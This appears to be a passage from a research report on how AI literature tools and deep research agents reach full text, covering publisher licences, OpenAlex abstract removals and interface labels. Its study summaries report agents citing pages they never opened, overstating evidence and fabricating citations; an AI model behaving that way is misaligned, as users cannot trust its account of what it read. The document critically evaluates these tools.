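When LeapSpace uses a partner publisher's article in an answer, the user sees a brief snippet and a link to the publisher's site, according to Elsevier's page for publishers, *Inquire about LeapSpace today, the research-grade AI workspace*. The user still needs a subscription to open the article. A user without one can therefore get an answer based on the article's harms table but be unable to see the table. The same can happen in ScienceDirect AI, which answers from its whole collection regardless of what the user's library has bought. Only its Reading Assistant, a chat about a single document, requires the user to have access to that document.

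Google's Scholar Labs, launched on 18 November 2025, takes a research question and returns papers, explaining how each one answers it. *AI + Google Scholar* (Price, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the explanation comes from the full text "if available". That could mean available to Google's crawler or to the person searching, which may differ if a trial is paywalled.

Google is clearer about Quick Read, which it added in August 2026. The feature turns a paper into a short presentation focused on the user's query, with sections on answers, methods and caveats. The link appears only for logged-in users, on English articles they can already open (Google Scholar, *Quick Read*, 2026). Google worked with publishers to include articles that users get through a subscription. Researchers at different universities may therefore see Quick Read links on different papers, but each can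 check the summary against the article.

Google's policies for publishers describe what seems to be the same arrangement, called Mediated Reading. A publisher chooses which journals to include, can withdraw some or all of them at any time, and can measure how much people use them. Google may use the text this way only on Google Scholar. Joining doesn't permit Google to train Gemini, its language model, on the articles.

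### What the reader's own library has agreed to

If a tool has no deal with a publisher, users can upload the PDF themselves, but the right to read an article doesn't always include the right to give it to an AI tool. Elicit makes this point to its enterprise customers in an undated help page, *Acquiring AI rights from your publishers*. It advises them to ask publishers whether a licence covers the full text or only abstracts, and whether it allows uploads to outside platforms such as Elicit. Griffith University Library's *Taylor and Francis Journals* page says users can't enter library content into AI tools unless the licence explicitly permits it.

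Many licences have had no clause on AI. For *AI license language with major publishers*, a librarian reviewed agreements that began in 2024 and found AI clauses from only 4 of 22 publishers: Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and the engineering society IEEE. The librarian searched for the word "artificial" and did not cover clauses on text and data mining, which can also restrict AI use. A licence without an AI clause may therefore still forbid uploads.

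Elsevier's terms varied widely from one customer to another.

| Elsevier customer | Use of subscribed articles with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Hungarian consortium | None |
| Irish consortium | Only in a closed system hosted solely for the subscriber, with no training of an outside company's tool |
| Oregon State University | Only in a self-hosted or closed system solely for the university, with no training at all |
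| Canadian consortium | Outside tools may receive only limited portions, for research, in a closed or self-hosted system |
| Swiss consortium | Allowed if the system is self-hosted, or if the outside provider agrees not to train on the articles |

Suppose the migraine trial is in an Elsevier journal, and researchers in Zurich, in Budapest and at Oregon State can all open the PDF and want to upload it to a commercial research assistant. In Zurich this would probably be allowed, provided the vendor promised not to train on uploads and kept the article from third parties. In Budapest it would break the licence unless national law overrode it, and at Oregon State it would be a breach unless the assistant ran on a system reserved for the university.

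Some newer agreements cover AI. The trade magazine InPublishing reports that a three-year deal between Taylor & Francis and Jisc, which negotiates for UK universities, includes AI use among its new features. What the deal allows will depend on its exact terms, as with the Elsevier clauses.

### Publishers' reasons and the objections to them

Publishers worry about losing their readers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Zero-Click Readership* (2026) describes people who take in and even reuse research through an AI overview without opening the source. Publishers that can't show a library how much its researchers read their journals will find it harder to defend the subscription price.

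Consensus addressed this worry in Baltimore, where Olsen said that 45% of its searches led someone to a paper's page or a full-text link, compared with under 1% for general chatbots. The comparison probably overstates Consensus's advantage, because the papers' pages are on its own site and a visit to one may bring the publisher nothing. Still, even a fraction of that 45% could be far more than publishers get from a chatbot.

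Money is another reason. Nicholson (2025), in *A Smarter Way to License Research Articles for AI*, proposes licensing citation statements from many publishers as one dataset, with payment that rises as models use it more. Like abstracts, these snippets would help people discover an article without replacing it, and they would make chatbots' answers more reliable. Nicholson co-founded Scite and works for the company that bought it, so the proposal is also an argument for Scite's product.

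One reader objected in the comments that a lack of legal access has never stopped an AI company. The reply was that companies able to buy hundreds of thousands of processors can afford to license some research. Perhaps they can, but that doesn't mean they have to pay. In January 2026, a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen argued that AI won't bring publishers the windfall many of them hope for.

The claim about reliability also needs some qualification, because licensed text doesn't help if the tool picks the wrong paper. In one of Mi's tests, Scite's assistant failed to find relevant sources on open access in libraries. It then cited a study of physical tests for people with a rare joint condition, and described that study as a general synthesis of open-access trends.

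Librarians object that they have already paid for the articles. Consensus's partnerships lead told the publishers that libraries most often asked to see the content they subscribe to in the product. Publishers can reply that those subscriptions were priced for human readers, and that an outside tool might keep the articles or use them to build a competitor. The Canadian licence addresses that fear by forbidding competing commercial products, and the Swiss one by requiring a promise not to train AI models. With such terms available, a complete ban for Hungarian researchers seems hard to justify.

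Tay's broader complaint is that some publishers withdrew abstracts from open indexes once they saw that they could license them. According to Library Learning Space, this weakens AI tools, causes keyword searches to miss paywalled articles and leaves people who study science itself with poorer data. The publishers' side is that abstracts are valuable and AI companies had been getting them for nothing. But the withdrawal also hurts people who never use an AI tool, and it puts products without publisher deals, such as Undermind, at a further disadvantage.

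Authors object most to the use of their work for AI training, since those who have signed over their copyright usually get no say in what the publisher licenses. De Gruyter Brill says its agreement with Consensus rules out training, sends readers back to the published article and makes authors' work more visible. This addresses training only for that one agreement, and it doesn't address payment. EBSCO, for instance, promises compensation to publishers and doesn't mention authors.

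A model licence for AI use could clear up some of the confusion without settling any of these disputes. In February 2025 Todd Carpenter argued in The Scholarly Kitchen for such a licence, like those that simplified library contracts in the 2000s. Publishers could still refuse any of the four rights, but librarians could find out much more easily which ones their library had.

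## General deep research products: what they can open on the web

A chatbot company's deep research product answers the migraine question mainly from the open web. ChatGPT deep research, Gemini Deep Research, Claude Research, Perplexity Deep Research and Microsoft 365 Copilot Researcher can all find the trial's page on the journal's website, along with news stories, press releases and blog posts about the drug. In *“Deep Research” Literature tools what are they and how are they different?* (2025), Tay compared OpenAI's product to someone searching with a web browser. In March 2025 the product could often access preprints, open-access papers and PubMed, but it couldn't open the full text of paywalled papers.

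### How the products reach papers

A deep research agent plans its work, runs a search and gets back a list of results, each with a web address and usually some text from the page. Gemini searches through Google, and Microsoft's Researcher searches through Bing. The agent can then open a page or PDF, read it and search again. It can also cite a result without opening the page, after reading only the text that came with the search.

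Some systems divide the job among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines one in which sub-agents each write a research note of about a page. Another agent writes the report from those notes and a numbered list of web addresses, and it may also use information from the titles in the list. A sub-agent could read the migraine trial's harms table but leave it out of its note, in which case the agent writing the report would not receive the information about liver enzymes.

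Users can also supply material. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, the product can use uploaded files, connected apps and websites that the user picks. Gemini accepts uploads and can search the user's Gmail and Drive, including PDFs stored there. Uploading the migraine trial's PDF is the surest way to get its harms table read, if the library's licence allows it. But Microsoft says Researcher can't process images in the documents it receives, so it would miss a table printed as an image.

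Connectors to Scite, Consensus and Undermind let ChatGPT and Claude search academic collections too. Tay, who had already searched those collections separately, wrote in September 2026 that it was better to turn the connectors off for deep research.

The developers of an academic tool such as Undermind can tell from its fixed index whether they hold a paper's full text or only the abstract. A web agent has no such record and must work from whatever each page returned. It may find a free copy of the trial on an investigator's homepage, or a regulator's document that lists the liver results, but it may also choose much weaker sources. Tay saw OpenAI's product cite library guides and librarians' blogs, sometimes even when asked for scholarly sources.

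OpenAI lets users restrict a search to particular websites. A user could limit it to PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and get mostly papers the agent can read in full. The answer would then probably leave out the paywalled migraine trial. Researcher has no such control, and an administrator can only turn its web search on or off.

### What happens at a paywalled article

If the migraine trial is behind a paywall, the side effects the agent can report depend on what the journal's website or another site sends back.

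| What happens | Text the agent gets | What it can report about safety |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't open the page | A passage in the search results | Perhaps "well tolerated" |
| The page opens | Title and abstract | "Well tolerated" |
| The page includes a preview | Abstract and perhaps the first page | "Well tolerated", with more background |
| The website blocks the agent | An error message | Nothing, unless the search results included a passage |
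| The agent finds a free copy elsewhere | Full text, possibly of an earlier version | Raised liver enzymes in 12 of 150 people on the drug |
| The agent signs in with the user's account | Full text | The same |

In every row, if the text the agent got includes the result, it can write that the drug reduced migraine days by 1.8 a month and give the same link to the journal's page. An agent that read a free manuscript in a university repository might still cite the journal. A reader who clicked the link would then hit the paywall and might wrongly conclude that the agent had seen only the abstract. The manuscript could also differ from the published article if the investigators corrected a number during peer review.

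A blocked page is the easiest case for an assistant to handle honestly. In *Error from testing URL Context Tool*, a developer posting as sseo describes asking a Gemini model about a Reuters article. Google's page-fetching tool returned an error, and the model replied that it couldn't access the page, possibly because of a paywall or login. But when an agent is writing a long report with dozens of sources, it can move on to another page or use the passage from the search results.

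Fetches also fail for other reasons. *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, one tester's notes from around March 2026, describes a valid public PDF that the same tool failed to load in every run. This was a single file, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Abstract pages are more troublesome than blocked ones because the software registers no error. The page loads, has the right title, and contains a plausible answer to the question about safety.

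### What the makers say about paywalls

On their help pages, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic explain how to start a report and choose its sources, but none of them mentions paywalled articles or what the product does when a website blocks it.

| Product | Sources the maker lists | Paywalled articles | Date of the help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | Public web, chosen websites, uploads, connected apps | Not mentioned | November 2026 |
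| Gemini Deep Research | Google Search, uploads, Gmail, Drive, NotebookLM notebooks | Not mentioned | January 2026 |
| Claude Research | Web search, connected Google apps | Not mentioned | June 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Researcher | Bing, the user's work files and messages, connectors | Not mentioned in the general FAQ; a special mode can open them with the user's login | FAQ undated; special mode June 2026 |

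The Gemini row comes from Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, and the Claude row from Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*. Perplexity's agreements with Wiley give it access to some paywalled journals, at least for the educators and students covered by the first deal.

Google tells developers in *URL context* that its page-fetching tool can't open paywalled pages or pages that require a login. The tool first looks for a stored copy of the page and visits the live site if it finds none. *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API* lists this tool among those available to the developer version of the Deep Research agent, so that agent probably can't use it to read a paywalled article. The consumer app presumably has the same limit, but Google doesn't say so on the app's help page.

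The tool also gives developers a status for each URL, showing whether retrieval succeeded. Ordinary users would find this useful too, but it wouldn't show how much of a paper the agent had retrieved. The status for the migraine trial could be "success" even if only the abstract loaded.

Microsoft has gone furthest towards opening paywalled pages. In October 2025, *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* announced a mode that gives the agent a virtual computer with a browser. Microsoft says the agent can open paywalled sites if the user approves the credentials. Someone with a university login could in principle use it to reach the harms table, much as Elicit's browser extension fetches PDFs available through a subscription. In June 2026 the mode was available only through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and an administrator had to enable agents first.

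All these companies promise citations. Anthropic says that links to the original material let users know "exactly where each insight originated", but users can't tell from a link whether Claude read the abstract or the full article. ChatGPT's reports include a list of sources and an activity history, which should help users reconstruct what the agent did. OpenAI doesn't say whether the history distinguishes an abstract page from a full paper.

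### How often agents open what they cite

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked whether seven systems had opened the pages they cited. Each system answered about 125 research questions from four existing test sets. The researchers ran OpenAI and Anthropic models through developer interfaces with web search, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT deep research or Claude Research. Gemini Deep Research was also tested, but it returns only a report and its links, so the researchers could not check which pages it had opened.

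Adding up the four test sets gives these totals:

| System | Links cited | Links opened | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST, an open research agent | 594 | 341 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1,574 | 395 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1,233 | 173 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 3,303 | 67 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 3,060 | 36 | 1% |
| DR Tulu, an open research agent | 2,120 | 5 | 0.2% |

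Paywalls can't explain most of this. The researchers collected the full text of the cited documents to score the reports, so the agents presumably could have opened most of them too.

The Luna figures are the most informative, because the researchers could see what the model received. On the largest test set, Luna worked almost entirely from search passages. Their median length was 585 characters, or roughly 95 words, which is shorter than the 134-word average for a title and abstract in the collection that Ajith and colleagues described. In 45 of its 65 reports on that set, Luna opened none of the pages it cited.

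The Claude figures look worse, but they are weaker evidence because Anthropic encrypts the page content in its search results. Nobody outside the company can see how much text the models read from those results without fetching the page separately, and it could be a lot. In the test setup for *CITECHOICE* (2026), which used a different search service and an OpenAI model, each result included up to 10,000 characters of the page. That is around 1,600 words, enough for a whole short article or about a quarter of an average one.

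Counting a paper as "opened" can also overstate how much of it an agent read. Singha Roy and colleagues treated a preprint's abstract page and its PDF as the same link, so loading only the abstract counted as opening the paper. QUEST receives only an extract of each page, which a separate model selects to match QUEST's request. That extract could easily leave out a result the request didn't cover.

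The same study tested whether having the full documents makes reports more accurate. For 61 questions, the researchers gave two of the models the full text of everything they had cited, turned off web search and had the models write the reports again. They also tried instructing models to state the conditions of each result and avoid overgeneralising. An AI judge then assessed how many of the main claims materially overstated the evidence.

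| Condition | Luna: claims overstated | Sonnet 5: claims overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Full text alone helped only modestly, and the instructions helped Sonnet 5 more than the documents did. Combining the two helped most, probably because a model needs both a reason to look for limitations and the pages where authors describe them. The judge is fairly rough. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of its decisions to flag a claim, although two humans sometimes disagreed with each other too.

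### Closed papers and comparisons with academic tools

In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested seven research agents through their ordinary web interfaces. Six were general products, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the seventh was Edison, a specialised literature agent. The researchers gave each agent the same prompt five times, asking it to find up to 20 papers from before 2005 on how strongly calcium binds to a heart muscle protein, and to extract the measurements. They compared the results with the 19 papers behind a table in a 2006 review.

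Claude found 54% of the papers on average during the Opus 4.8 period. ChatGPT found 39% during the GPT-5.5 period, and Edison found 30%. Across all seven agents, 63% of the real papers cited were publicly accessible, compared with 91% for Edison alone.

The study doesn't record whether an agent opened any given paper. But if the general products couldn't get past paywalls, they must have described many of the closed papers from abstracts, search passages or other authors' accounts. Edison's high share could mean that it favours papers it can read in full and so missed some of the older closed ones. The test covered one narrow topic with a single prompt, so these patterns may not hold in a field with newer literature.

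The agents were also much worse at supplying the measurements than models that already had the papers. Even when pooled, ChatGPT's five runs recovered 37% of the expected values and experimental conditions. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the PDFs of eight of the papers and a prompt it had written itself, it recovered 90%. Much of this gap presumably comes from papers the agent never found, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of access alone.

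Tay warned in September 2026 that web-based tools may be more likely than academic ones to make up sources. In the results here, Qwen made up 45% of its distinct citations and GLM 29%, while ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Edison made up none.

In an earlier comparison, which Tay described in March 2025, 17 PhD researchers rated reports from six tools. Elicit came first with 7.3, followed by Undermind (6.8), OpenAI's deep research (6.1), Ai2 Scholar QA (5.4), Perplexity (4.8) and Gemini (3.9). Elicit sponsored the evaluation, so its first place deserves some scepticism. OpenAI's deep research scored higher than Ai2 Scholar QA, which has an academic index of millions of full-text papers. A strong model can apparently make up for some of its lack of access, at least when people rate the finished report.

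Scores for citation accuracy vary even more. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of 40% to 80% across generative search engines and deep research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test, in which scores ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search. In a third test, on 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These tests define accuracy differently, and a system can score high without using the full text.

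### What the ten-model audit can show

A finding in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) seems to show that AI tools favour papers they can open. Naser asked ten commercial language models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Of the 69,557 references the models produced, 40,529 matched real publications in Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. Depending on the model, 77.3% to 91.8% of the matched references were open access, compared with a usual 50% to 55% of the published literature.

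The models almost certainly produced these references from their training data, without searching the web. Naser accessed them through their developer interfaces and chose models that could write without retrieving documents first. He mentions web search only for a separate model, which checked a sample of 225 references afterwards. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 56.8% of the references failed verification, which would be strange if the models had copied titles from search results. Most of the failures closely resembled real papers, as if the models had reproduced them imperfectly from training data.

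The audit therefore can't show which papers a deep research product finds or opens. It also doesn't show that the models were trained on the open-access papers, since a model can learn a title from other papers' reference lists.

Naser attributes the gap to training data containing more open-access papers, which seems plausible. Another part of the gap probably arises because heavily cited papers are more likely to have a free copy somewhere. The typical verified reference had several hundred citations or more, against 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. A better baseline would be the open-access share among equally well-cited papers in the same four fields.

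The size of the gap also depends on what counts as open. *The machine use of human beings* (2026) classes 86.5 million of 124 million journal articles from 1945 to 2025 as subscription access, which leaves about 30% open. It counts free-to-read articles without an open licence as closed, because the publisher could withdraw access at any time.

Memory could still influence a deep research report indirectly, because the model chooses the search terms and may look for papers already in its memory. If those are mostly famous open-access papers, it could search by name for a well-known trial that is free to read and never search for the paywalled migraine study.

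## Coverage counts: how much of the literature is read in full

Elicit has given the most direct count of how often a commercial research assistant reads whole papers. It told users in an email that it was using the full text of 40% of the papers in an average report, up from 30%, after adding an estimated 10 million full texts in a month. For the other 60%, it used only the abstract. The email is undated, but a timestamp in its web address decodes to 4 April 2025. Elicit doesn't seem to have published a newer figure, and the share may well have changed since.

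At that rate, a report on 80 papers would draw on 32 full papers and 48 abstracts.

In another undated email, Elicit announced that it had added 10 million papers to its index, mostly in biomedicine. These are different from the 10 million full texts, and Elicit didn't say how many of the added papers came with their full text. Adding papers without their text could lower the share that Elicit reads in full.

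### A share of what?

Elicit's 40% is a share of the papers in its reports. It can't be applied to the 138 million papers advertised on Elicit's *AI for academic research* page, because a search favours relevant, recent and well-cited papers, which may be more or less likely than the rest to have free copies.

The browser extension's gain of 30 percentage points for users with no subscriptions has yet another denominator. In its launch email of about 29 May 2025, Elicit gave that gain only for papers that its own search had added to a systematic review, not for papers the user had uploaded. The share of papers read in full without the extension may also differ between reviews and reports, so adding the gain to the 40% gives only a rough guess at the share Elicit would read in full for a review with the extension.

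Other counts in this field vary even more, mostly because they measure different things.

| What the count covers | Out of | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers Elicit used in full | Papers in an average Elicit report | 40% | April 2025 |
| Extra full texts from Elicit's extension | Papers from Elicit's search that reach extraction in a systematic review | 30 percentage points | May 2025 |
| Papers in Ai2 Scholar QA's full-text search | Papers in its abstract search | About 11% | 2025 |
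| Open-access PDFs in OpenAlex | All works in the index | About 13% | 2026 |
| Publicly accessible papers | Real papers cited by the seven research agents that Romanov, Bax and Niederer tested | 63% | 2026 |
| Links the agent opened | Links cited by the six systems whose browsing Singha Roy and colleagues could check | 0.2% to 57% | 2026 |

The OpenAlex row uses the figure of more than 60 million PDFs from OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), rather than the 50 million on its help page. The share looks low partly because the index now includes many records from data repositories. If nearly all the PDFs belong to the 271 million standard records, the share of those records with PDFs would be about 22%.

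The index figures don't measure how many of the papers in an answer the tool read in full. A tool with full text for only a tenth of its index could still read most of the papers in an answer if the question is in a field where free copies are common. The two bottom rows come closer to measuring this, but the agent may not have read a publicly accessible paper, and a link it opened may have led only to an abstract.

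### Astronomy and pharmacy

The share of papers that are free to read varies widely by field. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that can read only open-access papers. The paper cites estimates that about 46% to 50% of newly published papers are open access, with the share below 10% in pharmacy, about 50% to 55% in biomedical research and above 80% in astronomy.

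Suppose someone asks a research tool one question about exoplanets and another about how pharmacists prepare a migraine drug. The tool can read a paper in full only if its text is open, and it bases each answer on 50 papers. If those papers are typical of their fields, the tool could read more than 40 of them in full for the exoplanet question but fewer than 5 for the pharmacy question. Both answers would still have the same number of citations and be worded with equal confidence.

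An average like Elicit's 40% can hide large differences between reports. If half of all reports used 75% full text and the other half used 5%, the average would still be 40%. Elicit hasn't broken its figure down by field, so a pharmacist has little reason to expect 40% in their own reports.

The field rates need some caution because they come largely from work published in 2018, and open access has grown a lot since then. Research Information's *Gold OA reaches record 44pc share of global research output* (2026) reports that gold open access, in which the publisher makes the article free, accounted for 44% of journal articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025, after quadrupling over the past decade. Pharmacy's share is therefore probably higher now, at least for new papers. But questions about established drugs also depend on older trials, many of which are still behind a paywall.

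The papers a tool can read in full are far from a random sample. Weidener and colleagues point out that the most prestigious journals still rely mainly on subscriptions, and that publishing an open-access article in a *Nature* or *Cell* journal costs €9,500 to €11,390. Researchers in high-income countries write about 80% of the articles for which someone pays a publication fee. In a table of migraine trials, the harms column might therefore be complete for trials from well-funded groups that paid for open access and blank for the rest, including some of the largest trials in the field.

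Weidener and colleagues also connect paywalls to a result from Lau and Golder (2025), in which AI literature tools found 39.5% of relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for conventional searches. Paywalls are unlikely to explain most of that gap, because a tool can find a paywalled paper through its title and abstract, which conventional searches mostly rely on too.

A high open-access rate also doesn't guarantee that a tool reads full papers. Weidener and colleagues' agent has a fast mode that uses only titles, abstracts and citation data in every field, including astronomy. Only its deep mode downloads PDFs.

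### How OpenAlex lost abstracts

For many paywalled papers from Springer Nature and Elsevier, OpenAlex can no longer supply even the abstract.

OpenAlex got most of these abstracts indirectly. It inherited many from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft closed in December 2021, and took others from PubMed or scraped them from publishers' websites. Leiden Madtrics' *Q&A about Wiley's decision to open its abstracts* explains that OpenAlex stores each abstract as a list of words and their positions for copyright reasons. Software can use the positions to put the words back in order.

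In November 2022, OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's paywalled articles. Augustyn (2023), in *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*, asked on the OpenAlex forum why most of the publisher's abstracts had vanished, including those for *Nature*. An OpenAlex developer replied that the cause was copyright and licensing. The developer said most of the abstracts had come from Microsoft's database without an open licence, and that OpenAlex had been in direct contact with the publisher.

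Abstracts for Elsevier's paywalled articles disappeared from OpenAlex in November 2024, apparently at Elsevier's request. In October 2024, OpenAlex had abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's journal articles published from 2022 to 2024 and 83% of those from all publishers, according to *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024). Kramer expected OpenAlex to lose about 1.1 million abstracts from those three years and up to 11.5 million from all years. By September 2025, it had abstracts for only 22.5% of Elsevier's articles from 2022 to 2024, according to Library Learning Space (2025), which summarised an article by Tay.

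Kramer found that abstract coverage for Springer Nature was 48% in OpenAlex and 34% in Crossref. The publisher sends Crossref only the abstracts of articles under a CC BY licence, while OpenAlex also keeps the abstracts of paywalled articles if a free copy exists in a repository. A researcher who deposits a manuscript in a university archive may therefore keep the paper's abstract in OpenAlex.

The removals have little effect on the overall figures, since even 11.5 million abstracts are only about 4% of OpenAlex's 271 million standard records. Most of the 40% of records that Borrego and Urbano found without an abstract must have lacked one for other reasons, including technical faults. In early 2026, OpenAlex fixed a fault that had kept about 3 million already collected abstracts from 2024 to 2026 out of the data it gives to other software.

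### Why publishers did it

Neither publisher seems to have publicly explained the removals in any detail. For Springer Nature, the closest thing to a stated reason is the developer's reply about copyright. Elsevier doesn't seem to have given a reason.

Kramer suspects a commercial motive. In 2024 Elsevier announced an AI tool that uses abstracts heavily, and it also sold another developer the right to use and display abstracts from its journals. Free copies in OpenAlex would weaken both businesses. Webster (2026), in *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata*, also mentions revenue and publishers' own AI products, but adds that many AI tools collect content aggressively and with little control. Publishers want proper attribution, which they can do little to ensure once an abstract is in an open index.

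Those concerns are reasonable, but they don't require publishers to withhold abstracts. Wiley sells AI companies access to its articles and still opened its abstracts. In the 2026 biomedical audit *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, Crossref had abstracts for 99.1% of 218 Wiley papers and for none of 360 Elsevier papers.

### How much biomedicine has lost

The same audit suggests that the removals have affected biomedicine much less. OpenAlex lacked an abstract for only 23 of the 4,000 papers. Even if all 23 were Elsevier's, OpenAlex had abstracts for 337 of the 360 Elsevier papers, or about 94%. That is hard to reconcile with 22.5% unless biomedical papers, or the ones in this sample, are unusual.

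Both may be true. PubMed had abstracts for more than 99% of the sample and is one of the sources OpenAlex draws on. The sample also included many papers from MDPI, Frontiers and PLOS, which publish only open-access journals, so its Elsevier papers may also have been open access more often than usual. Either way, the abstract of a migraine trial is probably less likely to be missing than that of a paper on chemical engineering, a field that PubMed mostly doesn't cover.

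### Abstracts that aren't abstracts

Kramer counted an abstract as present if the record had any text in the abstract field. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, checked what that text was. They drew 10,000 English-language journal articles at random from OpenAlex, all with at least one citation and some text in the abstract field. Two people and two AI models rated 1,000 of them. After the people settled their disagreements, a model applied the resulting rules to all 10,000.

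It rejected 12% of the texts. The largest group, 29% of those rejected, had too little content, often because OpenAlex had only the conclusion of an abstract from PubMed. Others were citation details, cookie banners, passages from the introduction, or abstracts cut off mid-sentence, many at exactly 200 characters.

If the tool had only the conclusion from the migraine trial's abstract, it would have the claim that the drug was effective and well tolerated, but not the number of participants (300) or the size of the difference (1.8 days a month). It would still record the paper as having an abstract, and a user who saw the label "abstract only" would expect that text to contain at least the main result.

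The 12% depends on how strict the raters are. Before they discussed their ratings, one rater rejected 6.8% of the texts and the other 23.1%. The rate also varies with publication date, from about 20% for papers from before 2000 to about 6% for those published since 2020. Kim and colleagues expect more failures among uncited papers and papers in other languages, which they left out.

### Searching without abstracts

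A missing abstract does the most harm to tools that use abstracts to decide which papers to consider. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Logic Mill, a system that compares documents by their embeddings, leaves out papers without abstracts because it can't represent them. In May 2024, 45.5% of the works in OpenAlex had no English abstract. Consensus also removed records without abstracts in the Deep Search run that Tay documented.

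When OpenAlex has no abstract for a paper, its semantic search uses the title alone. In early 2026, 197 million of its 413 million embeddings, or 48%, came from titles. A title such as "Prevention of migraine in adults: a randomised trial" would be enough for a search on migraine prevention, but it wouldn't help someone searching for trials in chronic migraine.

Without an abstract, an open-access paper can be easier to find than a paywalled one. OpenAlex's ordinary search covers titles, abstracts and any full text it has, so it can still match the body of an open paper whose abstract is missing. The abstracts that the publishers had removed were those of paywalled papers, for which OpenAlex often had no other text except the title.

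General deep research products may do better here than specialised ones. Elsevier's abstracts are still on its website, where a web agent can read them unless the site blocks it. A tool that depends on an open index could also fetch abstracts from publishers' pages, but Library Learning Space notes that this is less efficient and that publishers may block it in future.

Semantic Scholar, which supplies both Elicit and Undermind, seems to have faced similar requests. When Kramer (2024) told OpenAlex users about the removals in *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex*, Tay replied that Elicit and Undermind had begun to replace some abstracts with notices saying they couldn't be displayed because of a request from the content owner. Tay had seen this only for Springer and Elsevier papers. The tools may still be able to use these abstracts for ranking or screening, but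 a user who sees only the notice can't tell whether they do.

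## Inspection of the interfaces: what users are told about the text read

Suppose a research assistant reports that the migraine drug was well tolerated and cites the trial. A user who wants to know whether the tool had access to the trial's harms table can look in four places: the company's marketing page, its help page, the label on the paper, and the citation in the answer. The first two describe the product in general, and the label describes what text the tool has for that paper. Only the citation can show which text that sentence is based on.

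Much of the evidence on labels and citations comes from librarians, especially Tay, who have clicked through the products and described what they saw. Such inspection can't establish whether the text displayed is the text the model used.

### Marketing pages

On a page about its reports, Elicit promises that every claim links to the exact quote from the source paper. Elicit could keep that promise for the migraine trial by reading only the abstract, which contains the words "well tolerated". *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed*, a Colorado School of Mines library guide that seems to reproduce Elicit's sales copy, advertises extraction from hundreds of papers, "even data mentioned in tables". Elicit can extract data from tables only for papers it has in full.

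Undermind's *AI built for scientific literature* is more direct about access, stating that the company fetches open-access PDFs and the user uploads the rest. It also promises that "every citation is verified" but doesn't define "verified", which may mean only that each cited paper exists.

The size of a collection is even easier to misread. Mi gives Scite's own counts as of June 2026, which are 306.3 million works, of which 41.2 million (about 13%) are full texts. If an advertisement or a library guide credits Scite with more than 280 million full-text articles, that number must be a count of works, with or without full text.

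Mi compares Scite's 41.2 million full texts with 200 million articles for Undermind and more than 220 million papers for Consensus. The last two figures are the sizes of whole indexes, and those companies, like Scite, don't have the full text of most of what they index. The matching figure for Scite is 306.3 million, so the comparison is misleading in making Scite look by far the smallest of the three.

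### Help pages

A good help page gives the rule a tool follows, as Elicit's do for its fallback to the abstract. Anthropic's *Literature access* sets out the order in which Claude looks for a paper's full text:

1. an open-access copy, found through Unpaywall (a database of free versions), Semantic Scholar or PubMed Central
2. publishers for which the user has an access key
3. the user's library proxy
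4. the publisher's own page

Claude saves the files it retrieves to the session, so a user can open the one for the migraine trial and look for the harms table. If Claude reached the fourth step and the trial is behind a paywall, the file may contain little more than the abstract. Anthropic documents Claude Research separately, so its users can't assume it follows the same order.

Google has explained much less about Scholar Labs. In its 2026 update, Google Scholar says it will provide a brief description of how each paper might help, but not whether that description is based on the abstract or the body. A spokesperson had earlier said that Labs uses the full text "if available". Tay (2025) had to infer most of the process from the interface.

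Help pages are also less informative about agents than about fixed pipelines. Tay, in *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search*, observes that people who use a vendor's agent have almost no insight into how the vendor set it up. Users therefore need a record of which papers the agent opened for their question.

### Labels on papers

Elicit puts a two-part label on each paper. The first part gives the source, either Elicit's own search or the user's library. A green plus sign means that the user has added to the record, usually by supplying a PDF or using the browser extension. The second part gives the content status, which has four possible values.

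| Label | Meaning | What Elicit can do with the migraine trial |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Elicit has the full text ready for extraction | Use the harms table, if the software can parse it |
| Full text from Library | Elicit found the paper by searching and matched it to a PDF the user already had | The same, from the user's copy |
| PDF link available | Elicit knows where the PDF is but couldn't download it | Use the abstract until the user uploads the PDF |
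| Abstract only | Elicit has only the abstract, because it hasn't tried to get the full text yet or because it tried and failed | Use the abstract, perhaps only for now |

"PDF link available" sounds like good news, but a paper with this label is no more readable to Elicit than one marked "Abstract only".

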